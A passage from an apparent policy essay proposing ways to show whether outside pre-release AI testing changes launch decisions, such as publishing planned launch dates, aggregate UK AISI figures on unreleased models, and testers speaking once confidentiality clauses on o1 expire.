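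The most useful evidence would be a company's planned launch date, recorded when testing begins and again when the evaluator reports, with both dates published after the release. If launches slipped more often after bad reports than after clean ones, that would show that outside findings influenced launches. If the dates never moved, the view that outside testing leads companies to fix problems but doesn't change launches would be right, at least about timing. Embedded evaluators could also ask to see internal decision papers, which would show whether the people who approved a launch had read the outside findings.

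Models that never launch matter just as much, but they usually have no system card, so a finding that led a developer to abandon one would go unpublished. UK AISI could publish yearly totals of the unreleased models it tested, the serious problems it reported, and the cases in which a developer changed, delayed or abandoned the model. Totals without names would reveal much less than the list of models that ministers refused to publish.

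People who tested o1 in the autumn of 2024 may also soon be able to describe what they told OpenAI before the launch and what it did in response. If they signed OpenAI's two-year confidentiality clause, it is now expiring, though they still couldn't disclose trade secrets.
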